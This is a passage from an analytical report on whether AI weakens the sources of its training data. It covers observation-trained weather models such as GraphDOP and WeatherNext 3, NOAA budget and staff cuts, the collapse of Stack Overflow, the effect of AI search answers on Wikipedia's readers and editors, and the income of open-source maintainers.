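ECMWF's GraphDOP removes the physics-based model from training as well. *Learning from nature* (2025) calls it the first global system to make skilful forecasts several days ahead after training only on observations. GraphDOP takes instrument readings from one 12-hour window and predicts the readings for the next 12 hours. The actual readings from that second window are its training signal, so nobody has to supply a map of the atmosphere.

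To make these predictions, GraphDOP combines the readings into an internal state on a grid of about 100 km. It moves that state forward in three-hour steps, then converts it back into the measurements each instrument would make. It can also predict the temperature or wind at a place with no instrument. Boucher and colleagues show that it can produce a complete map of high-altitude winds from patchy wind reports, which suggests that it learned how wind relates to the other quantities the instruments measure.

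*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues) compared GraphDOP with the IFS for June 2022, scoring both against instrument measurements. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's near-ground temperature forecasts started with an error of 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the IFS, and remained more accurate until about day four. Its near-ground wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate.

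These are impressive results for a system with no physics-based training data, but they cover only one summer month. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, perhaps partly because it had no snow observations. The comparison also used the IFS at GraphDOP's resolution, which is coarser than that of ECMWF's daily forecasts. And GraphDOP trains directly on weather-station reports, so it can learn the quirks of individual stations, whereas a physics-based model represents each station only as part of a large grid cell.

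Other groups are trying the same approach. *OCELOT* (2026) presents a short-range forecasting system that doesn't need reanalysis as a training target. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) introduces ObsCast, a regional system that learned only from observations and is competitive with operational physics-based forecasts. But the same paper says observation-only systems still have "a significant performance gap" compared with operational physics-based ones.

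By April 2026, ECMWF was running a daily prototype of GraphDOP that delivered a forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrived. In November, ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) described the work to run it in real time. The official AIFS still had what Boucher and colleagues call a "hard dependency" on 4D-Var.

### WeatherNext 3

Google's newest forecaster uses many more raw observations than its predecessor but still uses the physics-based analyses. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from two ECMWF analyses and adds hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth. The latest image is at least five hours newer than the latest analysis, so the system can issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. For rain, the hourly updates extend the forecast range by two to three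 hours.

WeatherNext 3 learned from ERA5 for 1959 to 2015 and from ECMWF's daily analyses and short forecasts after that. It also learned from satellite estimates of rain, records of tropical cyclones, and temperature and humidity reports from roughly 20,000 weather stations and from ships and buoys. Rasp and colleagues held out 5 percent of the stations for testing. At those stations, the model's short-range temperature forecasts had up to 40 percent less error than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and up to 30 percent less than WeatherNext 2.

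Training on the stations left the forecasts with strong biases where stations are sparse, in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. Rasp and colleagues fixed most of this by adding "pseudo-stations". For every hour of training data, they picked 2,000 random locations and filled in the values from ERA5 or ECMWF's analyses. Training therefore still depended on the physics-based system for data the instruments could not supply.

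Google also had to retrain for the IFS upgrade of May 2026. It used ECMWF's trial data from January onwards and kept adding data until the end of June. In a six-week test that summer, WeatherNext 3 beat ECMWF's own AI ensemble by roughly 10 percent at forecasting conditions above the surface up to a week ahead. So one of the best forecasters available in late 2026 used raw observations in more ways than before but still depended just as much on ECMWF's analyses.

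### Record-breaking weather

Physics-based models may also be needed to forecast weather unlike any in the training data, because they calculate from physical equations instead of learning from past weather as AI models do.

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports a test of this by Zhang and colleagues. They searched ERA5 for every heat, cold and wind event in 2018 and 2020 that broke a record set between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, they found about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, across different regions and seasons. They compared forecasts from ECMWF's main physics-based model with those from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, an AI model from a team in Shanghai.

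Two of the three AI models forecast the weather of 2020 better overall than the physics-based model. But the physics-based model beat all three on record heat, and the results for cold and wind were similar. The AI models generally forecast temperatures too low during record heat and too high during record cold. They did worse when records were broken by larger margins, as one would expect if their forecasts were pulled towards the range of their training data. The physics-based model's advantage on records was largest at short range, when people most need a reliable warning. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

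All three AI models are older ones that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce a range of possible outcomes, which is more likely to include an extreme. Wessel and colleagues found that one newer model, WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the record heat of 2022, even when the forecasts were compared with weather station measurements. The weakness that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not a permanent feature of AI forecasting.

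The evidence on newer models is less encouraging for wind. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles at individual weather stations in ordinary and extreme conditions. The raw physics-based wind forecasts were better at substantially more stations than the AI forecasts, though statistical corrections removed much of the difference. Less is known about extreme rain, which Zhang and colleagues did not study and Rasp and colleagues left for future work because heavy rain is too rare to score forecasts of it reliably.

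None of these comparisons included a system that learned only from observations. GraphDOP trains on 10 to 20 years of readings, while many models trained on ERA5 use about 40 years, so GraphDOP has fewer extremes to learn from.

### Instruments and the people who know their faults

The physics-based model is the part of the old system that AI forecasters could stop needing. GraphDOP already trains and runs without it, and its forecasts are improving. It still trails higher in the atmosphere after the first day or two, and no one has shown that it can handle record-breaking weather, but the results so far don't suggest that either problem is insoluble.

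However, none of these systems can work without instruments. During some satellite outages in 2022, HealDA's errors were only 5 to 10 percent larger for most variables. A conventional system would have had some extra protection, because its running forecast carries forward information from earlier readings.

Someone also has to know when an instrument is wrong. Suppose a satellite's thermometer drifts upwards by a tenth of a degree a year. A system like GraphDOP trains by predicting the satellite's next reading, so it scores best if it predicts the drift too. If nobody corrects the data, the system could learn to forecast temperatures that are slightly too high and still look accurate. Conventional assimilation can detect some drift by comparing the satellite's readings with a physics-based forecast, although ERA5's stratospheric bias shows that this can go wrong. Without that forecast, someone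 has to check the satellite against other instruments, such as weather balloons. Boucher and colleagues say that quality control "is still important" for GraphDOP, and they list systematic errors and changes in the observing system among the unsolved problems.

AI could do part of this work. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026) recommends using AI to find faulty readings and correct biases. Current methods mainly check for extreme values, while an AI system could examine a whole region as an image and flag the parts that look wrong. This could save a lot of work, since the US Navy's assimilation system has more code for preparing observations than for the assimilation itself. But the board wants to add these tools to existing checks, which include trusted "anchor" observations from weather balloons and from satellites that measure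 how the atmosphere bends radio signals.

The board found that progress in using AI to assimilate observations was "still limited". It blamed gaps in research funding, too few people trained in both fields, a slow path from research to daily use, and a shortage of graphics chips and good training data. It asked for longer, more consistent archives of observations, with satellite images going back to at least 2012. It also asked for a detailed new reanalysis going back to 2000 for training and testing AI assimilation, which means that replacing physics-based assimilation would require more physics-based training data in the near term.

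NOAA and NASA have already built much of the observation archive. In *Release of the NOAA-NASA Observational Archive for Reanalysis in an AI-friendly Format*, Frolov, Knezha and colleagues describe a free collection of readings from the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land since 1979. The two agencies spent three years on it, retrieving old files from tape and reconciling their separate copies. NASA contributed lists of when particular satellite sensors were known to be working badly. Most of the files were in a specialist weather format from the late 1980s, so the start-up Brightband converted a large part of the collection into one that ordinary data tools can read.

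Much of this material exists because scientists needed it for reanalyses. The atmospheric readings from 1979 to 2010, for example, come from files that NOAA prepared for an earlier reanalysis. The joint project ended in spring 2025, and Frolov and colleagues expect NOAA's and NASA's reanalysis needs to drive the archive's upkeep after that. If observation-only forecasting made reanalyses seem unnecessary, the agencies would have less reason to pay the people who find and repair faults in the observations.

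## Is AI's success taking money from weather institutions?

NOAA has lost many experienced staff since the start of 2025, and the White House has twice asked Congress to abolish the agency's research office. These cuts could damage the data that future AI forecasters learn from, but AI is undermining itself only if its success draws the money away. There is little sign of that in the United States so far. Officials and reporters attribute the cuts to cost, efficiency and a wish to do less climate research.

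### How AI could cost a weather service money

Physics-based forecasting is becoming hard to afford, with or without AI. Bauer estimates that if weather centres keep refining their models at the old pace, their next supercomputers will cost €150–250 million each. A global ensemble on a 1 km grid, which the field has long aimed for, would need more than 100 times as much computing as ECMWF's 9 km ensemble. A finance minister who compares these costs with the cost of an AI forecast may not realise that the AI system was trained on data from physics-based systems.

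The natural time to make such a cut is when a computing contract ends. NOAA signed a ten-year contract worth over $500 million in 2020, and the UK's Met Office signed one worth £1.2 billion in 2021. AI forecasters weren't competitive then, so these contracts aren't evidence of AI's effect on budgets. The two agencies' next purchases, around 2030, will be much better evidence.

Companies could also take a weather service's paying customers. Most private forecasters have so far built their products on public data, but Bauer thinks some big technology companies are determined to sell their own forecasts. A service that relies on commercial sales would then lose income. NOAA is less exposed because Congress provides most of its money. This warning isn't evidence that any service has already lost customers.

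There is better evidence that AI attracts skilled people inside weather services. NOAA's forecast-modelling office plans to build up its AI expertise partly by "reassigning the current workforce", according to *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The office is also continuing conventional modelling. It still aims for a global system with a 3 km grid that takes in new observations every hour, and it wants AI coding tools to help modernise its old Fortran programs. But the strategy gives no staff numbers, so it doesn't show how many people will leave physics-based work.

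Losing some staff may matter less than it used to. Dueben and colleagues expect coding agents to take over much of what engineers and scientists now do, which could let small teams develop physics-based models many times faster.

AI could also make physics-based forecasting more expensive, even if budgets stay the same. Training an AI model mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which hold about three significant digits, while physics-based models mostly use 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen. Chipmakers earn far more from AI than from weather, and Dueben and colleagues say AI already shapes the design of large computers more than traditional science does. Bauer warns that if future supercomputers handle only low-precision arithmetic, weather centres won't be able to produce reanalyses on them.

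### The US budget

The White House's budget request for 2026 included no money for NOAA's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, which runs ten laboratories and works with university institutes. Congress refused to close the office. The budget that became law in January 2026 gave it $649 million but moved some programmes to the National Weather Service, the part of NOAA that issues forecasts and warnings.

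The White House tried again for 2027. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the total request for NOAA at $4.54 billion, which is $1.1 billion less than in 2026. The changes vary widely between offices:

| NOAA office | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $649 million | $0 | −100% |
| Ocean Service | $843 million | $363 million | −57% |
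| Fisheries Service | $1,298 million | $768 million | −41% |
| Weather Service | $1,464 million | $1,504 million | +2.7% |

The committee's paper is only partly right to describe the research office's proposed budget of zero as a transfer of its work to other offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), some programmes would move, but funding for the laboratories, the university institutes and climate research would end.

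By mid-November 2026 Congress looked likely to refuse again. The House bill would keep the research office, with 2 percent less money. Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, reports that the Senate's draft also rejects the closure and keeps NOAA's funding the same or raises it slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the agency's total as $6.2 billion. This is still a draft, and both houses and the president have to approve a final version. Skinner (2026), in *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal*, reports that the Senate has passed a separate weather bill that would protect some forecasting jobs from hiring freezes.

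Money that Congress approves doesn't always reach researchers. *White House releases FY27 budget proposal* (2026), an April post on Gerard's site, reports 7 new NOAA grants in the first half of the 2026 budget year, compared with 379 in the same months a year earlier and a three-year average of 233. The late budget may explain some of the gap, but the post suggests that deliberate policy may also be a cause. It cites a public statement by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, that an appropriation is "a ceiling, it is not a floor".

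### Staff, balloons and satellites

The Congressional Research Service reports that NOAA's main accounts paid for over 12,200 full-time staff in 2024 and just over 11,000 in 2026, a fall of about 10 percent. The White House wants to cut about 1,500 more. E&E News' *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* reports more than 2,000 departures in 2025. This is compatible with the smaller fall in total staff because the departures include people whom NOAA later replaced.

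CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026) reports that the Weather Service lost about 15 percent of its staff and is now hiring mainly at entry level. By July 2026, the agency had filled 280 posts but was still hundreds short.

These losses may already have affected observations. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) describes an evening in April 2026 when five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City. That afternoon's official forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Several weather balloons in the region had gone up late or not at all that morning, possibly because of staff shortages. The missing readings could have contributed to the bad forecast, but nobody has shown that they did, and forecasters also miss tornadoes in fully staffed years. A Weather Service spokesperson said there was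 "no evidence of degradation" in the performance of NOAA's models.

The 2027 request would reduce observations further, mostly at sea. It would cut one budget for long-term ocean monitoring by 79 percent, to about $11 million, although NOAA says it would prioritize the drifting floats and buoys that forecasts use. It would also remove seven weather buoys, four of which are already out of order, and leave 97 working.

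GeoXO, NOAA's next series of geostationary satellites, is a much larger project, with the first launch due in 2032. The original plan was for six satellites carrying five kinds of instrument, at a lifetime cost of $19.6 billion. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the administration has reduced this to four satellites and two instruments, for $13 billion. With fewer satellites, NOAA would have less backup if one failed.

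The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the new plan in *Geostationary Weather Satellites* (October 2026) and found it unclear whether GeoXO would match what the current satellites can do. Former NOAA officials told science reporter Zhang (2026), in *White House Satellite Cuts Could Endanger Weather Data*, that the United States could lose critical data for storm and fire warnings.

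A gap in these data would also affect AI forecasters such as WeatherNext 3, which uses hourly images from geostationary satellites.

### Is AI a reason for the cuts?

The administration says that abolishing the research office would "streamline program management" and bring research closer to daily forecasting. It presented the staff cuts as a way to make government more efficient. The Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress* cites an internal message from April 2025 in which the White House told NOAA's satellite division to cancel GeoXO's main contracts because the programme's projected budget was "unsustainable".

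According to the broadcaster KVIA, the administration was also motivated by a belief that some GeoXO instruments would mainly serve the study of climate change, and a budget document said that weather forecasting should be the satellites' "exclusive" purpose.

Neither the Congressional Research Service's budget summary nor the House Science Committee's paper gives AI forecasting as a reason for any cut. The closest item in the committee's paper is a $47.8 million saving in satellite operations, partly from automation and partly from using private companies. That saving relates to how satellites are run, and would make sense even if AI weather models didn't exist.

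Governments don't always give their real reasons for budget cuts, but where the cuts fall can offer some evidence. An administration that thought AI had made physics-based forecasting unnecessary would presumably cut forecasting models and supercomputers first. This one requested slightly more money for the Weather Service and far less for fisheries, whose work AI weather models can't do. It also proposed cutting $8.3 million from the Weather Service's supercomputing, and the committee's paper doesn't explain why. This cut best fits the AI explanation, but it is only about 0.6 percent of the Weather Service's budget.

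The US record shows a source institution getting weaker, which is the third of the four links. The second link requires that AI caused this, which the record doesn't show. The NOAA Science Advisory Board likewise blames budget cuts for the loss of modelling expertise.

AI could still make the damage harder to see. NOAA now combines AI and physics-based forecasts in one ensemble, which beats either type of ensemble alone on most measures. If AI keeps improving the agency's scores, NOAA could lose many of its modellers and still truthfully report that its forecasts are better than ever, which would make the next cut easier to defend. Brian Tang, a meteorologist at the University at Albany, told Dineen that he expects existing models to stay about as accurate. He thinks the more lasting harm may be to the pace of improvement, which wouldn't show up in this year's scores.

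### Could AI free up money for better data?

In Bauer's hopeful scenario, weather centres put the computing time that AI saves into reanalyses and very detailed simulations. ECMWF now releases a new reanalysis about every eight years, so by the end of each cycle the data come from a model that is eight to ten years old. Bauer wants a new reanalysis every two or three years.

His figures allow a rough check of how far the savings would go. ECMWF's ensemble of 51 forecasts uses at least 2,550 computer nodes for about an hour, twice a day. An early estimate was that ERA6 would need 400 nodes running around the clock.

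- Daily ensemble: 2,550 nodes × 1 hour × 2 runs = 5,100 node-hours a day
- ERA6: 400 nodes × 24 hours = 9,600 node-hours a day

Using AI for the ensemble would therefore free about half the computing that ERA6 needs. This would help, but producing a new reanalysis every two or three years instead of every eight would take roughly three times as much computing, even at the same level of detail. Bauer accepts that weather centres can't afford this alone, and proposes that several countries share the cost and use the large research supercomputers that some of them already own.

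ECMWF would save the 5,100 node-hours only if it stopped making the physics-based ensemble forecast, but NOAA's results suggest that an AI ensemble does better alongside a physics-based one. Bauer doesn't expect centres to drop physics-based forecasts entirely in the near future, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

The case for spending the money this way is strong. Hersbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study that conservatively estimated the marginal value of ERA5 to society at more than €1 billion a year. If that is right, one year of ERA5 is worth at least as much as four of the supercomputers in Bauer's estimate. But the value is spread among everyone who uses the data, and little of it comes back to ECMWF as income.

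ECMWF is still investing in physics-based systems. It upgraded the IFS in May 2026, and it has started producing ERA6 with money from the European Union's Copernicus programme. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI is already taking money from the institutions that produce its training data, because ERA6 builds on nearly a decade of earlier research and its planners made many of their choices before AI forecasters became competitive. ECMWF's next long-term budget and the spending plans of the Met Office and the German weather service will be better evidence.

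Bauer, Dueben and colleagues, and NOAA's modelling office all expect physics-based models to remain in use. None describes a weather service that has already scaled them back because of AI. This is somewhat reassuring, although people who have spent their careers on these models may be inclined to see a future for them.

Besides spare computing time, Bauer's plan needs people who can improve the models. To ease the shortage of people who know both AI and data assimilation, the NOAA Science Advisory Board recommends retraining mid-career and senior scientists as well as training new ones. Retraining is harder when many senior scientists have left. Craig McLean, a former acting chief scientist at NOAA, told Dineen that the agency had lost 27,000 years of experience.

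The losses have reached the laboratories that build the models. Dunne, who works at one of them, is quoted by E&E News as saying it is now "a scramble" to make sure no essential skill is missing. Some of the modelling experts who left would have helped with the laboratory's next contribution to an international set of climate simulations. Outside NOAA, the administration plans to "dismantle" the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and the group of more than 100 universities that manages the centre is suing to stop it. If Congress restores all the funding for 2027, NOAA can advertise the vacant posts within months, but recruits will need years to learn what their predecessors knew.

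## What has happened to the websites that language models learned from?

The evidence that AI draws people away from websites is much clearer than the evidence that it takes money away from weather services. Programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, and ChatGPT caused at least part of the decline. AI answers in search results have reduced Wikipedia's readership, but there is little sign so far that they have reduced its number of editors. It is harder to show that these losses have harmed AI in turn, because language models kept improving while the sites declined.

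### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions in public, other programmers answer them for free, and readers vote each post up or down. These posts are useful training data because they pair real problems with solutions that people have checked.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) measured ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, chosen because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics at the time. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2023, starting 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and ending 25 weeks after it.

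Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change on Stack Overflow after the release and subtracts the change on the comparison sites over the same weeks. Anything that affects all five sites equally, such as the Christmas holidays, cancels out. The equation is:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

- Postsₚₜ is the number of questions and answers on site p in week t. Taking the logarithm means that the model compares percentage changes, which matters because Stack Overflow is far bigger than the other sites.
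- αₚ is the usual level of activity on site p.
- λₜ is whatever happened to all the sites in week t.
- Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise.
- β is the effect of ChatGPT, which is what the researchers wanted to know.
- εₚₜ is the variation that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

The estimate of β was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had about 15 percent fewer posts than if it had followed the comparison sites. This is an average over six months in which more and more people started using ChatGPT. By the end of April 2023, the gap had grown to about 25 percent.

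The raw fall was larger, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000, so Stack Overflow kept about 67 percent of its posts. If that share was 25 percent lower than the comparison sites' share, those sites must have kept about 89 percent of their posts (0.67 / 0.75). The method doesn't count the part of the fall that all the sites shared as an effect of ChatGPT.

This test is fair only if Stack Overflow would have kept pace with the other sites without ChatGPT. The researchers checked this by letting each site follow its own earlier trend, and by starting the data in 2019 instead of 2022. Neither change made much difference. The true effect may be larger than 25 percent, because some people in Russia and China got access to ChatGPT anyway and some mathematicians probably tried it.

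### Was Stack Overflow dying anyway?

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow began to fall around 2014, long before ChatGPT, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. One likely reason is that the site treated newcomers badly. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

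But the decline became much faster after 2022, as the site's own database shows:

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −39% in six years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% in one year |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% in one year |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% in one year |

Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by an average of about 8 percent a year. At that rate, programmers would have asked about 1.04 million questions in 2025, but they asked about a tenth of that. An unfriendly culture could explain the slow decline, but because it was there all along, it doesn't explain why the decline sped up so much.

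Programmers asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, or about 47 a day, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The July count was up from 1,076 in June, but one month is too little to show that the decline is over. These counts exclude deleted questions, and they don't measure how many people still read the archive, which holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

Nobody can repeat the early comparison on the recent figures, because chatbots are now good at mathematics and widely available in Russia and China, which leaves no unaffected sites to compare with. So only the 25 percent fall is a measured effect of ChatGPT, though chatbots are the most obvious explanation for the near-total collapse since then. Some of that collapse may also have been self-reinforcing. Among experienced users, answers fell more than questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest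 that answering became less rewarding as the audience shrank.

### Which questions disappeared

The loss of hundreds of thousands of questions matters more because they do not appear to have been mostly bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined the votes that each post received in its first five weeks. If ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions, the remaining ones should have scored better, but the votes hardly changed. The decline also extended beyond beginners. Compared with the other sites, posts fell by about 21 percent both among people who had posted 1 to 10 times before and among those who had posted 11 to 100 times. Posts by first-time users fell only slightly, although Burtch and colleagues, who used a different method, found a sharp fall among new users.

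Votes are a crude measure of quality and don't measure whether a question is new. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which Sharma and Li used the topic labels on about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023 to find combinations of topics that nobody had asked about before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month.

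That was encouraging at the time, because if programmers took routine questions to ChatGPT and new ones to Stack Overflow, the site would shrink but still supply what the next model most needed. The extra questions can't have continued on that scale, since the whole site received fewer questions in July 2026 than the 1,700 extra ones Sharma and Li counted.

The fall also varied between programming languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated it for 69 languages and found some of the steepest falls in Python and JavaScript, which are among the most widely used. Languages with more projects on the code-sharing site GitHub generally had larger falls in Stack Overflow posts (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT was trained on code from GitHub, so it could probably answer questions about those languages best, and programmers using them had the least need to ask a person. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's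 system for programming graphics chips, may have risen, as more people began to work on AI. This part of the study is weaker evidence than the 25 percent estimate because it had no comparison sites, since the other forums use different labels.

This is fairly good news for AI developers, because the archive lost the most where it was already largest and less on obscure languages, where each extra answer helps a model more.

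### AI answers in search results

Most people reach a website through a search engine, and in May 2024 Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers that appear above the usual links and cite a few sources. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported in July 2025 that Google users are less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives figures for this pattern. About 18 percent of the searches it covers produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview only 1 percent of the time.

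These figures can't show that AI Overviews caused the difference, because Google displays them for only some kinds of search. Someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol, for example, may be less likely to click even without an overview.

A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) removes that problem. PPC Land reports that the experiment covered 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer. AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5 percent. The fall from 15 to 8 percent in the browsing data is a drop of 47 percent, so AI Overviews may well have caused most of it. Google argues that people who click after an AI Overview are more interested in what they find. It also argues that AI Overviews make searching better, but people in the experiment rated their searches no higher with them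 than without them.

News publishers used to gain from services that showed snippets of their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite research showing that Spanish news sites lost traffic when Google News closed in Spain. Readers click through from a page of headlines to the stories, but they may not need to after reading an AI answer.

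News may be less exposed than most websites, though none of the click figures above separates it from the rest. The advertising company Index Exchange recorded fewer advertising opportunities in 2025 at 69 percent of the publishers it works with, but PPC Land reports that the largest falls were in health and education. This makes sense because an AI system can explain the symptoms of flu from old articles but needs a reporter to find out what a city council decided last night.

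The studies of clicks don't measure whether lost traffic has led to less original reporting. Some publishers have made cuts. In April 2026 the German company Bauer Media Group announced that it would close a digital subsidiary, with the loss of 160 jobs, and gave fewer clicks because of AI Overviews as one of three reasons. But closures don't show how much reporting has been lost, because a website that closes may have mostly repackaged other people's stories, and a publisher can dismiss its only court reporter while keeping its website open. Measuring the effect would require counting original stories before and after AI Overviews arrived, and comparing publishers that depend heavily on Google with publishers that don't.

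### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia publishes detailed traffic data, so it is a good place to measure how AI answers affect a single site. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) reports that people viewed 8 percent fewer pages between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The figure depends on telling people from bots, which has become difficult. For example, a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be automated. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) count more than 88 billion page views by crawlers and other bots in 2025.

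In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation calls the loss of visitors from Google "a structural shift" and doesn't expect it to reverse. The foundation says nearly 90 percent of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured how much of the loss Google's AI Overviews caused in 2024. They took about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German and compared how many monthly visits each version received from search engines. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. Most readers of the German version are in Germany, where Google introduced them only in 2025. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones. In a second comparison, with French articles, the fall was 4.82 percent. The average of the two estimates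 amounts to about 100 million fewer visits a month.

The result is fairly solid but could still be wrong. The language editions had already drifted apart slightly in the months before May 2024. If causes unrelated to AI made them drift afterward by more than about 40 percent of the largest earlier drift, the researchers could no longer rule out zero effect.

The 5 percent loss in the Wikipedia data can be consistent with the 40 percent drop in the experiment, because many of the Wikipedia visits never involved an AI Overview. Suppose that 40 percent of the searches came from the United States, that 90 percent of those used Google, and that each AI Overview cut clicks by 40 percent. A total loss of 5 percent would then require an AI Overview on about 35 percent of U.S. Google searches (0.05 / (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4)). That is about double the 18 percent for searches in general, but it is believable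 for the factual questions that lead to Wikipedia. The required share would be lower if readers in other countries also saw AI Overviews, and Google extended them to more countries later in 2024.

AI answers can increase activity on a site they draw on. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study of Reddit by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found more comments and more commenters in communities exposed to AI Overviews. Reddit rarely ranked near the top of Google's ordinary results, so it had fewer visits to lose, and it stood to gain more attention because Google's AI answers cite it very often.

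### Wikipedia's editors

A fall in readers harms AI only if editing falls too. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers and 273,000 editors, so about 0.02 percent of readers edit. That is almost exactly the share in the rough 2011 estimate that Vincent cited. Because so few readers edit, most of the readers Wikipedia loses are not editors.

The best evidence on editors comes from two studies, and neither shows a clear effect. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had the model behind the free version of ChatGPT write encyclopaedia articles with the same titles as 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles, then scored how similar each was to the original. If ChatGPT reduces the need for Wikipedia, the articles it matches most closely should lose the most activity.

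As predicted, the articles that ChatGPT could imitate received fewer views after its release, relative to other articles. The difference was about 29,000 views a month in an article's first six months. These articles also received about seven fewer edits a month by the same comparison, but that difference could be chance (the 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero). For older articles, the difference in edits was close to zero. Monthly figures show that edits to the articles ChatGPT could imitate stayed about level after its release, while edits to the other articles rose. ChatGPT may have prevented a similar rise, or something else may have drawn editors to the other articles.

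That study ended in November 2023. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) followed English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. The researchers looked at edits to articles, the pages where editors discuss articles, and the pages where they set policy. They found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that it had altered the long-run trends. However, they only compared parts of Wikipedia with each other. Without an unaffected site for comparison, like the Russian and Chinese forums in the Stack Overflow study, a slow effect on every part of Wikipedia at once would be hard to detect.

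Wikipedia's long-run trends are worrying in themselves. Reeves and colleagues found that a shrinking core of editors does a growing share of the policy work. The Wikimedia Foundation says that Wikipedia isn't replacing its most active administrators fast enough. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board, reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Edits rose by 37 percent over the same period, so people who joined years ago are doing more work.

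Registrations began to fall long before chatbots, and Henner doubts AI is the main reason. He thinks younger people have moved from reading articles to scrolling through short content, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". But he also says Wikipedia has recruited editors most successfully when readers noticed a mistake and fixed it. If he is right about that, the readers lost since 2024 include some people who would have been editing Wikipedia in 2030. The data end in July 2025, so they can't rule this out.

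### Open-source maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone can use and change for free, and most modern programs contain many packages of it. Some of the people who maintain these packages earn money from the attention their work attracts. For example, a programmer who visits a package's website to read the instructions may notice a paid version or hire the maintainer as a consultant.

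*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could cut off this income. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI agent build it. The agent chooses and installs the packages, so the user may never visit their websites or know their names. A maintainer can then earn less even as use of the package grows.

Their argument is a mathematical model in which AI has two opposite effects. It makes software cheaper to write, which encourages developers to start new projects, and it reduces the reward for sharing them. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, then:

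- reward per user = (1 − v) × the old reward
- cost of writing software = (1 − v)^(β/θ) × the old cost

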